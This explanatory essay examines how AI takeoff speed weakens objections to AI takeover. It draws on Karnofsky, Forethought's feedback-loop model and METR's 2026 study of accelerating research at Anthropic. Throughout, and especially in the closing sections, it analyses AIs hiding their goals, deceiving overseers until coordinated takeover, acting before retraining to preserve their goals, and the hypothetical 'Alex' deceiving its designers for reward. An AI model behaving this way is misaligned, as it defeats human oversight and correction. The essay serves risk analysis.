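# How takeoff speed changes the strength of balance-of-power and warning-sign objections to AI takeover

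## Three objections to AI takeover, and what takeoff speed means

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control of the world against people's will. Whether one happens depends on whether AI systems would ever try and whether people could stop them. Someone who doubts that they would try can still want to know whether they could succeed, just as a country monitors a friendly neighbour's army. Takeover capability is the level of ability at which AIs acting together could overpower people if they tried.

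People who expect an AI takeover attempt to fail usually give one of three reasons. The warning-sign objection is that humans would see the attempt coming and stop it. The balance-of-power objection is that many companies and governments will have powerful AIs, so no single AI could overpower the rest. The no-body objection is that AI exists only on computers, so it has no body to fight with and people can always shut it down. The protections these objections describe exist today, but much of the dispute is over how long they will hold up as AI improves, which is why the speed of improvement matters.

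### Karnofsky's replies

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) briefly answers all three objections. By "defeat", Karnofsky means that AI kills, enslaves or forcibly contains people. He thinks this could happen even if AI only ever matched a skilled person working remotely. Earlier writers had mostly based the case on superintelligence, AI so far beyond people that it could invent overwhelming weapons or manipulate almost anyone. Karnofsky argues that whoever trained the first human-level system could run a huge number of copies on the same computers. The copies could earn money and rent more computers, and before long their population could rival humanity's.

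He responds to the objection that AIs lack bodies by arguing that they could recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and make money from research and trading. He asks readers to imagine a planet of highly skilled humans, about as numerous as the people on Earth and growing fast, who want to bring down our civilisation but can act only through the internet. Few governments would feel safe just because these attackers were far away. He grants that the off switch would be an obstacle for AIs, but expects a large population of them to find servers that people could not easily shut down, for instance by having human allies rent the property.

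He calls the balance-of-power objection reasonable against many horror stories about AI and military technology. But he thinks it doesn't help if AIs collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate. The outcome then depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans, and it makes little difference which company or government owns which AI.

Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough. He compares the situation to civil wars and revolutions, where people quickly go from not fighting to fighting once they see a chance to act together and win. In his scenario, a few AIs are caught stealing or lying, the world keeps using AI, and the other AIs mostly behave well until they can act together.

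All this rests on Karnofsky's stated premise that, for some reason, people keep building AIs that coordinate with each other to overthrow humanity. That is a fair way to isolate the question of whether AIs could win, but the three replies depend on the premise to different degrees. The reply about bodies needs little of it, since many copies of a single AI would be enough, while the reply about balance of power depends on it entirely. People who make the balance-of-power objection reject this very premise, because they think AIs belonging to rival firms and states will want different things and get in each other's way. It may be true that coordinated AIs would win, but that doesn't answer the objection. The essay addresses how AIs would come to coordinate only in a footnote, where Karnofsky suggests that they could open email accounts and write to each other. This explains how they could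 communicate, but he leaves for other essays the harder question of whether they would have reason to side with one another against the people who run them.

The three replies also leave out how fast AI improves. The comparison with revolutions concerns how quickly a population of roughly fixed ability gets organised, but a population of AIs, unlike a crowd, might become ten times more capable over one summer. The reply therefore holds at any pace of improvement, so it can't be used to estimate how much time a warning would give. Elsewhere in the essay he describes a feedback loop in which AIs research ways to run more AIs on the same hardware, but he doesn't use it in the replies. They are the same whether the loop takes a decade or a month, and it is hard to believe they are equally good in both cases.

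### What takeoff is

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it. Research is the key ability because AI that can do it can work on building better AI.

The standard definition of takeoff speed comes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He measured the time between a system at about human level and one vastly more intelligent than all of humanity combined. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, he called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Matthew Barnett writes in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), a catalogue of about a dozen meanings of the word, that Bostrom thought a slow takeoff would give governments time to react and developers time to test each more powerful system in turn. He thought a fast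 takeoff would leave so little time that events inside a single project could decide the outcome.

The terms have since come to refer to shorter takeoffs. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra describes a "slow" view in which the world goes from automated science to something unrecognisable within years, which Bostrom would have called moderate. "Gradual" is a clearer word for a takeoff that lasts years, and "rapid" for one that lasts months or less.

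Two forecasters can both predict a takeoff of about a year and mean largely different periods, because they choose different start and end points. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model, simulates takeoff from AI that fully automates AI research and makes human researchers obsolete to superintelligence, defined as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks. The simulated takeoffs range from one that lasts months to one that stalls until more computing power arrives. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, starts much earlier, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020), and stops at 100%. Davidson treats the step from there to superintelligence as a separate quantity.

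In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed defining takeoff speed by economic growth instead. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year, and fast otherwise. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now, so even a "slow" takeoff would be far outside anyone's experience. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), writing for the research group AI Impacts, searched estimates of world output reaching far back into prehistory for times when output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over an interval four times as long. He found two apparent cases, one of them around the beginning of agriculture. Both were before 3000 BC, where the records are thin. Barnett notes that Christiano's test leaves out the possibility that output never doubles within a year, which he calls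 "no takeoff". This could happen even if superintelligent computers existed.

The economic test has a more serious problem when applied to takeover, because it tracks AI's effect on world output, and AI could become able to overpower people before output changes much. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky said he mainly expected growth to stay near 5% a year until everybody suddenly dies. He argued that regulation and reluctance can keep AI's early products out of the economy. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, for example, achieves little when design was never the slow part. His point about measurement can hold even if his forecast is wrong. Davidson makes a milder version of it in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, which separates capabilities takeoff (how quickly AI's abilities improve) from impact takeoff (how quickly its effects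 grow in a particular domain). AI's capacity for takeover depends on its abilities, but the public mostly notices its effects, and so will notice late if abilities run well ahead of effects.

### Duration, continuity and onset

"Slow" and "fast" also combine three things that can vary separately. Duration is how long takeoff lasts in calendar time. Continuity is whether capabilities rise in small steps or in jumps. Onset is how long it takes for takeoff to begin, which forecasters discuss as "timelines". For example, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) covers only onset. It estimates when AI will be able to do AI research, but not how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

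Raemon writes in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024) that this confusion kept people on the forum LessWrong arguing past each other for years, because some meant "smooth" by "slow" and others heard "a long way off". Raemon argues that a smooth takeoff may well arrive sooner than a sharp one, because if AI improves in small steps, developers use each step to help build the next, whereas in a sharp takeoff nobody applies AI seriously to AI development until near the end. Christiano had made a similar claim, that slower takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky thought this misleading because, although the impact comes sooner relative to superintelligence, people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect the big effects to be further from today.

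A continuous takeoff can still be dangerous. The size of a jump is usually measured by how many years of progress at the previous trend would have produced the same improvement, a method Barnett takes from the researcher Katja Grace. A takeoff with no jumps by this measure can still be over in months. Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023) compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is about as high as the point a millimetre away, but nobody would want to ski down. Continuity guarantees that a weaker version of a dangerous system exists before the dangerous one. How long people can study the weaker version depends on how long the takeoff lasts, and Yudkowsky gives an example in which they have two hours.

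His example raises another difficulty, which is that a small difference in ability may completely change how an AI behaves. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators may do nothing because it expects to get caught, while a slightly more capable one that can hide everything may act. Karnofsky's revolutionaries wait for the same reason. Christiano, by contrast, expected that AI which is "merely very powerful" would come first and change the world so visibly that people would already be alarmed by the time anything stronger arrived. Yudkowsky replied that Covid had alarmed the world too, and regulators had kept to their usual slow pace. The two disagree about institutions as well as AI, and evidence about one does little to settle their disagreement about the other.

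When takeoff begins also matters, because the time before it can be used to prepare, though that may not be the most useful time. The 2023 post *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs OpenAI's reasons for preferring an early start and a gradual takeoff. The argument is that a month during takeoff is more useful than a month before it, because regulators tend to respond to systems that already exist and safety researchers learn most from experiments on powerful ones. The post's authors were not fully convinced. One commenter objected that no company can simply choose a slow takeoff, because the speed depends mostly on the technology. If so, a developer that hurries now is certain to lose preparation time and may not get a slower takeoff in return.

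### What each objection depends on

The warning-sign objection works only if the time left after a warning sign is longer than the response time, which is the time people need to notice the sign, convince others, reach a decision and carry out an effective countermeasure. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects rapid AI progress to force decisions far faster than human institutions can comfortably make them, with no room for long deliberation or slow trial and error. Suppose, for illustration, that an unmistakable sign appears a quarter of the way through takeoff and an effective response takes a year. A four-year takeoff would leave three years to respond, which is plenty, but a four-month takeoff would leave only three months.

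The balance-of-power objection holds only if rivals stay close and oppose each other. Whether they stay close depends on both lag and takeoff speed. Lag is how many months a rival is behind the leading developer, and the capability gap is how much more the leader's AI can do at the same moment. The faster AI improves, the larger the gap that a given lag produces. Cotra considers a country with a six-month lead. If those six months translate into centuries of weapons technology, the country probably has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all its rivals combined. In a gradual takeoff, the same six months might mean somewhat better drones. A slow, continuous takeoff also probably puts powerful models in more hands, as *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* concedes. This adds both possible counterweights and systems that could go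 wrong. Even perfectly matched rivals are no protection if their AIs take the same side against people, and measuring lag can't rule that out.

The no-body objection depends on how long AIs need people to build, power and repair the machines they run on. Cotra's two pictures of takeoff suggest that a faster takeoff doesn't always reduce this protection. In the fast picture, AI software improves rapidly for months while physical technology barely changes, so AIs far more capable than people might still need people to keep the power on, at least until physical technology advances rapidly too. In the slow picture, automating physical production is part of what drives takeoff, so by the time AI is far beyond human ability, people may already have put robots in factories because they were profitable. A gradual takeoff could therefore leave AIs less dependent on people when they become able to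 take over, although people would have had years to see the robots being introduced.

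## What sets the speed of takeoff, and how fast AI is improving now

How long takeoff lasts depends mostly on what happens once AIs can do AI research. Progress might keep speeding up as better AIs become better researchers, or it might slow down after an early burst because easy discoveries run out faster than the AIs improve. A short calculation shows which conditions lead to each outcome, and since November 2026 there has been some evidence from inside a leading AI company about how fast AI is improving.

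### The feedback loop

Developers can improve AI by using more computing power (compute), which comes from more and better chips, or by improving the software. Software here means everything except the chips: training methods, training data, model design and the programs that let a model use tools. Chips come from factories that take years to build, whereas a software improvement can run on existing chips almost at once, so most arguments for a rapid takeoff are about software. A "software intelligence explosion" means that AI progress accelerates because AIs are improving AI software, without more chips.

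Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a feedback loop. A company has AI that can do every task its human researchers do, and it runs many copies on its own chips to look for better software. When the copies find a way to make AI twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research, and the next improvement comes sooner. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each later one takes more work.

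Which effect wins depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Write S for software efficiency and C for total research effort to date, in units that make both equal 1 at the start. Then:

S = C^r

If r is 2, doubling C makes the software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, C has to quadruple before efficiency doubles. In general, efficiency doubles when C grows by a factor of 2^(1/r).

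The number of chips stays the same, so the AIs add research effort in proportion to S. Each doubling of S needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, because C has grown by that factor in the meantime. But the AIs are also twice as efficient as they were at the same point in the previous doubling, so they do the research twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before.

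When r is exactly 1, the exponent is zero and every doubling takes the same time. When r is above 1 the doublings get shorter, and when it is below 1 they get longer. Over ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, modest differences in r lead to large differences in doubling time.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes one month |
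|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | about 53 months |
| 1.0 | 1.0 times | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | about 6 months |

This formula has no upper limit. At r = 1.2, it implies an infinite number of doublings within about nine times the length of the first one. That is impossible, so r must fall as software approaches the best that chips can run.

The formula also counts only thinking and leaves out the chips that researchers need to test their ideas. If AIs come up with ten times as many ideas but the company has no more chips to test them on, progress will be less than ten times faster, though it's hard to say how much less. In interviews for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, AI researchers estimated that having a tenth of the compute would make their progress 40% slower. If they are right, people can do a lot with few chips, and extra thinking can make up for much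 of the shortage. But they were guessing about having less compute, and their guess may not tell us much about a company that suddenly has hundreds of times more researchers than its chips can keep busy.

Training a new model can also take months, and the AIs can't benefit from their discoveries until they have trained a successor. Forethought thinks this would slow the loop but not necessarily stop it, because more efficient software also shortens training runs and reduces the compute needed for experiments.

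### Forethought's estimates

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a simulation to quantify the feedback loop. The simulation starts when a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AIs that each think 30 times as fast as a person, which gives it 900 times as much thinking on a fixed number of chips. Forethought ran the simulation many times, varying three uncertain quantities.

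One of these is how much faster software improves as soon as AIs take over the research. Forethought's range is 2 to 32 times the pace of 2020–2024, with a median of 8. The range is based partly on a survey of five AI researchers. When the interviewers asked directly how much faster overall AI progress would be, the answers averaged about 5 times, but when they asked about each source of speed-up separately, the answers implied 14 times. The survey's estimate is uncertain because it comes from so few people and depends heavily on how the question was asked.

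Forethought uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a median of 1.2. It estimates r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If efficiency doubled every six months while research effort doubled every year, for example, r would be 2. Forethought's earlier paper reviewed several measures of software progress and settled on a doubling time for efficiency of about six months. One estimate, from the research group Epoch AI, is that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, though the true figure could be between 5 and 14 months. The price of running a language model of a given quality has halved faster, about every 3.6 months since late 2021, but part of the fall came from cheaper chips and lower profit margins. Forethought measured research effort mainly by counting researchers,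 and later adjusted the resulting r for the shortage of chips and for AIs getting smarter as well as more numerous.

The last quantity is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Forethought estimates 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, which would make software between a million and ten million billion times more efficient. Forethought says this estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork and calls it a massive remaining uncertainty.

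The simulations give about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress at recent rates would happen in one year, and about a 40% chance that it would happen in four months. They give about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in one year. Getting from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, to ChatGPT took about three years. The calculation leaves out new chips that arrive during the year, which would speed up progress further, and pauses to check that the new AIs are safe, which would slow it down. Forethought has little confidence in the exact numbers.

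Forethought's own inputs suggest that the first speed-up matters at least as much as whether r exceeds 1, which people often treat as the line between a harmless takeoff and a dangerous one. Suppose software had been doubling every three months, as Forethought assumes, and AIs then made it improve eight times as fast, so that the next doubling took about 11 days. Even with r at 0.7, the formula above gives seven doublings in under eight months, compared with 21 months at the old pace. Only then would the doubling time be back to three months. A company that went through this would end up more than a year ahead of the old trend without an explosion.

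A value of r above 1 is also less explosive than it sounds. Forethought assumes that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. Starting from the median of 1.2, r would drop below 1 after a sixth of the doublings left before those limits, or between 1 and 2.7 orders of magnitude of improvement. Progress would then slow down, though it would still be much faster than today. Forethought also assumes that researchers duplicate some of each other's work when many work at once, which makes the doubling time shrink or grow more gradually. When these simulations produce several years of progress in one year, the cause is usually a big initial speed-up that takes a while to wear off.

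### Doubts about the loop

Forethought reports that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are sceptical that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of software progress (a little over three doublings), whereas Forethought expects at least several. If "last" means "keep accelerating", the disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Forethought's median r gives only slightly more than one order of magnitude. The disagreement matters more for what happens afterwards, because AI would end up far less capable if progress immediately returned to its old pace after a tenfold improvement than if it continued at several times that pace for another year or two.

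A more basic problem is that nobody knows very well what past software progress consisted of. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind existing estimates could change them by close to a factor of ten. It suggests that most software progress may have come from better training data. Much of the measured gain may also have come from a few changes that help more as developers train with more compute. This complicates any estimate of r, because a software intelligence explosion is supposed to happen with the chips held fixed. If past software improvements worked largely because compute was growing, the same research would achieve less once that growth stopped. The effect of better data is harder to judge, because AIs might produce such data very cheaply, or it might depend on human experts and real-world results that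 AIs can't speed up much.

One could also accept the whole loop and doubt that it leads to general superintelligence. Much AI research gives quick results that a computer can check, which makes it good for AIs to practise on. An AI could become extraordinarily good at such research, and at mathematics and programming, while improving slowly at negotiating, commanding an army or running a supply chain, where feedback is slow and hard to score. Takeover capability probably needs at least some of those other skills. Forethought doesn't model particular abilities. It assumes that each doubling of effective compute, which is compute multiplied by software efficiency, will go on improving AI by about as much as in recent years. That has been a reasonable assumption so far, but in those years people chose what to train AI on and had customers in many fields to satisfy. On the other hand, AIs that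 are very good at research could presumably work on their own weaknesses, including how to learn from slow feedback. The objection is a stronger reason to expect uneven progress, and perhaps a delay, than to expect AI to stay harmless.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence on the current pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

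METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its staff said they would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Some press reports present those two numbers as the limits of a range, which overstates their precision.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only statistical error. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations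 for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Part of the acceleration shows up only in models that Anthropic had not released, so people outside the company could reasonably have missed it. Anthropic's documentation for a recent model, Haiku 5.5, gave a figure of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because METR had data on newer, unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that anyone looking only at released models could still argue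 that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models.

METR looked for bottlenecks that would stop AI progress over the next twelve months, such as a shortage of data, of chips for training or experiments, or of new ideas, and found no evidence of a significant one. Its staff were not confident in this conclusion, because their view of the bottlenecks changed several times as they learned more. They were confident, however, that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in AI progress.

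The index measures tasks with answers that are easy to check, and METR is unsure how far the acceleration extends to broader and vaguer work. This limitation bears directly on takeover. METR also noted that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. But METR said its figure could also be too low, because some growth rates seemed to have risen further in recent months and AECI had at times risen more slowly than AI's effects in the real world.

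Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement from Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them because the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, although he finds it hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research. His agreement gives those conclusions some support, since he has seen the missing evidence, but a company about to sell its shares to the public also has reasons to want people to think its research is going well. Halfway through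 the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety.

METR published a companion report on the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

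### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Acceleration alone doesn't show that the feedback loop is running, since a company can also speed up by having a good idea or buying more chips. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A new kind of model can raise the pace for a while even if AI did none of the research behind it.

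METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role when Anthropic's progress first sped up in late 2025. By October 2026, it attributed most of the acceleration to AI, perhaps about 80%, though it called this judgment very uncertain. AI mostly helped by assisting human researchers. It could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers at Anthropic told METR of signs that it might soon.

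If AI caused most of a doubling in the overall pace of AI progress, it must be speeding up researchers by far more than two times. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that software must have improved about two to three times as fast as before, because part of AI progress comes from training compute, whose growth did not speed up. Software progress needs both researchers and chips for experiments. If the two matter about equally and the supply of chips didn't speed up, the researchers' contribution has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the speed-up needed today at around ten times, as if each researcher had ten working days for every day that passed.

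Cotra notes that this fits informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. But METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, Infobae reports, because people had answered with little thought and because one person's productivity is not the same as a company's. It is also uncertain how much faster researchers would have to work to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written before METR's study, gives a guess that about 5 times would be enough. Anthropic had put the figure at about 40 times, roughly ten times the improvement it was then seeing. If Anthropic was right, even a real 12-fold gain would be far too small to explain a doubling.

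The amount of code that engineers write doesn't settle it either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer was contributing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. METR (2026) worked out two things an eightfold rise in code could mean. AI might have made coding at least 23 times faster while the extra code was worth little, because other parts of the job held researchers back. Or it might have made coding only somewhat faster while each extra piece of code was worth a lot.

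The most direct challenge to the 80% figure concerns chips for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute Anthropic used for training, but research also uses compute to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more chips. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour and research compute both double, for example, progress also doubles, but doubling labour alone would raise it by only about 46%. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. His argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, which are weaker evidence than a record of what it did. Still, if he is right, part of the speed-up depends on the supply of chips, which AIs can't increase by writing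 better software.

### The supply of chips

Fast-growing revenue and funding have let Anthropic and OpenAI increase their compute faster than the world's total has grown, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The researchers expect that this could end within a few years, once the leading companies have much of the world's supply. Their compute could then grow only about as fast as the industry makes chips. Speeding up chip production would take dramatic changes in an economy already spending close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure.

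A limit of this kind would matter mostly for a gradual takeoff. A five-year takeoff would be affected by the slower growth of chip production, and AI progress might have to wait for new factories. A six-month takeoff could be over before the supply of chips changed much, so its speed would depend on how much progress AIs could make with the chips their developer already had.

### How far this is from an explosion

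A doubling of the pace is a large change, and most people who follow the subject did not expect it so soon. Thezvi notes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In an explosion, though, the pace has to keep rising, with AIs doing enough of the work that their own improvement causes the rise. METR's comparison can't show whether this is happening, because it only sets the average pace before October 2025 against the average since. A company that doubled its speed and then held steady would give the same result as one that was still accelerating. The closest thing to public evidence of a continuing rise is METR's remark that some growth rates had recently gone up again, and Anthropic removed most of the detail.

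The study also doesn't measure r, because the derivation applies to AIs that do all the research, whereas at Anthropic people still choose most of the directions and do the parts that AI can't. While that lasts, human attention limits how much a better AI can add, and the pace could level off even if r is well above 1. It could also jump when AI takes over the last few tasks that only people can do. If Cotra is right that software is already improving two to three times as fast as before, the speedup from AI assistants has reached the bottom of Forethought's range for full automation, so the low end of that range looks too low.

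If the acceleration compounds, with each new model speeding up work on the next, Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She calls this extrapolation naive, and it depends on r staying high and chips not limiting progress, neither of which anyone has measured. The assumption that the pace will settle at about double has no better support. METR saw a significant risk of faster acceleration because it had found neither a clear bottleneck nor strongly diminishing returns.

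The speed-up so far would not turn a gradual takeoff into a rapid one. A takeoff that would have lasted four years at the old pace would last two at twice that pace, and people would still have time to notice what was happening and argue about it. AI would have to improve at an average of twelve times the old pace for takeoff to last only four months. In 2025, Forethought gave only about a one in five chance that AI progress would average more than ten times its recent pace over a year, but it made that estimate before anyone had seen the pace double while people were still doing much of the research.

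## When a warning sign leaves enough time to act

A warning sign protects people only if each of several steps succeeds in order. An AI has to do something that reveals the danger, and someone has to notice. Enough people with power then have to agree on what the behavior means and act, and their action has to work.

### Time available and time needed

A simple formula compares the time people have with the time they need:

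margin = K/v − R

If AI needs K more months of progress at the old pace to get from the first warning sign to takeover capability, and it is now improving v times as fast, it will get there in K/v calendar months. If the response takes R calendar months, the countermeasure arrives in time when the margin, K/v − R, is positive.

Take K as 24 months and R as 9. Both numbers are invented, since nobody has measured either.

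| Speed-up (v) | Months from first sign to takeover capability | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 15 months to spare |
| 2 | 12 | 3 months to spare |
| 3 | 8 | 1 month short |
| 10 | 2.4 | 6.6 months short |

The margin runs out when v reaches about 2.7. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before would leave a little time in this example, but METR's staff would not have been surprised by a figure of 3, which would leave none. The early speed-ups also remove the most time. Going from the old pace to double removes twelve months, more than going from double to ten times.

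These figures assume a steady pace. If AI progress runs at twice the old pace when the sign appears, and the pace then doubles every six months, takeover capability arrives after about seven and a half months instead of twelve. Someone who planned a response using the pace on the day of the sign would expect to finish three months early but would finish a month and a half late.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024) compares the problem to driving. A car covers some distance before the driver touches the brake, so even perfect brakes can't help if the obstacle is too close.

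### Small steps and jumps

Continuity matters mainly through K. If AI improves in small steps, some AIs should go through a stage where they are inclined to deceive people but are still bad at it. People catch them and can study them while they are too weak to do much harm. A jump can skip this stage. Leo Gao's *takes on takeoff* lists several reasons to worry about jumps, including that the time between a warning shot and the end could be short or even negative, and that the calm beforehand could make people feel safe. *Continuity assumptions* describes a world of jumps in which safety methods that worked on weaker systems usually fail on stronger ones, with no warning in between.

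A big enough jump makes K zero, so the margin is minus nine months at any speed. Slowing down after the jump would be too late to help, so people would have to prepare before seeing any warning sign. In a continuous but rapid takeoff, the signs do appear, and slowing AI development would give people more time to act on them.

Gradual AI progress doesn't guarantee a warning sign, because an AI has to try something before anyone can catch it. *Preparing for a warning shot* gives two reasons to think that some AIs would try too early. Developers often retrain and replace models, so an AI that expects to lose its current goals may gamble on a poor plan while it still can. AI abilities are also uneven, so an AI that is brilliant at programming may misjudge what people will notice and overrate its chances. A reader later commented that the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site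 that hosts AI models, seemed to be the kind of event the post described.

The post also allows for an exception if an AI is confident of passing its goals on to its successors, because such an AI would have less reason to gamble.

### Whether similar AIs would give fewer warnings

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has argued that this exception could be the norm. Training an advanced AI costs far more than running it, so a company that has one will probably run many copies instead of training a new model for every job. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to pay for access than to build their own. A rival state that builds its own will probably copy the method that worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers will also use the first advanced AI to help make the next one. Hubinger therefore expects that either nearly all advanced AIs will share human aims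 or nearly none will.

In the bad case, Hubinger thinks people would probably get no warning shot from AIs that hide their goals. Such an AI might act before it was ready if it feared that an AI with different goals would act first, or that its replacement would want something else. If the other AIs and the replacement all want what it wants, it can wait, and they could all act together when people could not recover. He also thinks a coordinated attempt is harder to bungle.

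A critic in the discussion that followed doubted the premise. The critic expected that fine-tuning, or further training for particular jobs, would give models different goals even if their basic design was the same. The critic also listed ways people could still get a warning. An AI too incompetent to have a real plan could do something bad enough to show how stronger ones would behave. A deceptive AI could make a mistake, or gamble because its developer was about to replace it. A researcher or another AI could also expose a deceptive AI. Only exposure by another AI clearly becomes less likely when AIs are alike. The critic argued that the other warnings would disappear only if AIs as a group jumped from barely being able to deceive anyone to being able to coordinate a takeover, and that arguments against sudden jumps apply to groups of AIs as much as to single ones.

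Another participant answered that no jump is necessary. AIs might learn to deceive people, and to judge their own chances, before they become able to take over. All these abilities could grow smoothly, and the first attempt would still succeed. Similarly, a ship's captain may never see a failed mutiny, even if discontent grows steadily, because the sailors keep quiet until enough of them are ready.

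The critic accepted this for attempts to take over the world but not for smaller deceptions. People deceive each other all the time without first making sure that they could conquer the world, and an AI might trick a chief executive into handing over a company's money. The critic put rough probabilities on the kinds of warning to expect, assuming that progress is smooth and that nobody has solved the problem by the time AIs can do the damage in question:

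| Kind of warning | Critic's probability |
|---|---|
| Minor harm, such as an assistant lying about what it can do | 95% |
| Acts comparable to crimes, such as embezzlement | 90% |
| Major damage that would be huge news | 60% |
| A failed attempt to take over the world | 20% |

The mutiny argument is persuasive about the last row, and the critic more or less concedes this by giving a low figure there. It is less persuasive about the rows above it, because an AI that wants to stay hidden until it can take over would have to give up every smaller gain along the way, and every other AI would have to do the same. The remaining dispute is whether an embezzling AI would make people much more careful, which depends more on people than on AIs.

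Similarity among AIs would also make each warning sign more informative. If most of the world's AIs are copies of one model, and one copy steals money to rent its own servers, investigators learn something about all of them. Acting on the sign would be harder, though, because withdrawing the model would remove most of the AI that people use.

### Good behaviour while people are in control

Training may give an AI a reason to hide warning signs. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* describes a hypothetical AI called Alex, which knows it is a machine-learning model and understands how its designers train it and how they think. While people control its rewards, Alex gets the most reward by always appearing safe, and by deceiving its designers when their mistakes lead them to reward deception.

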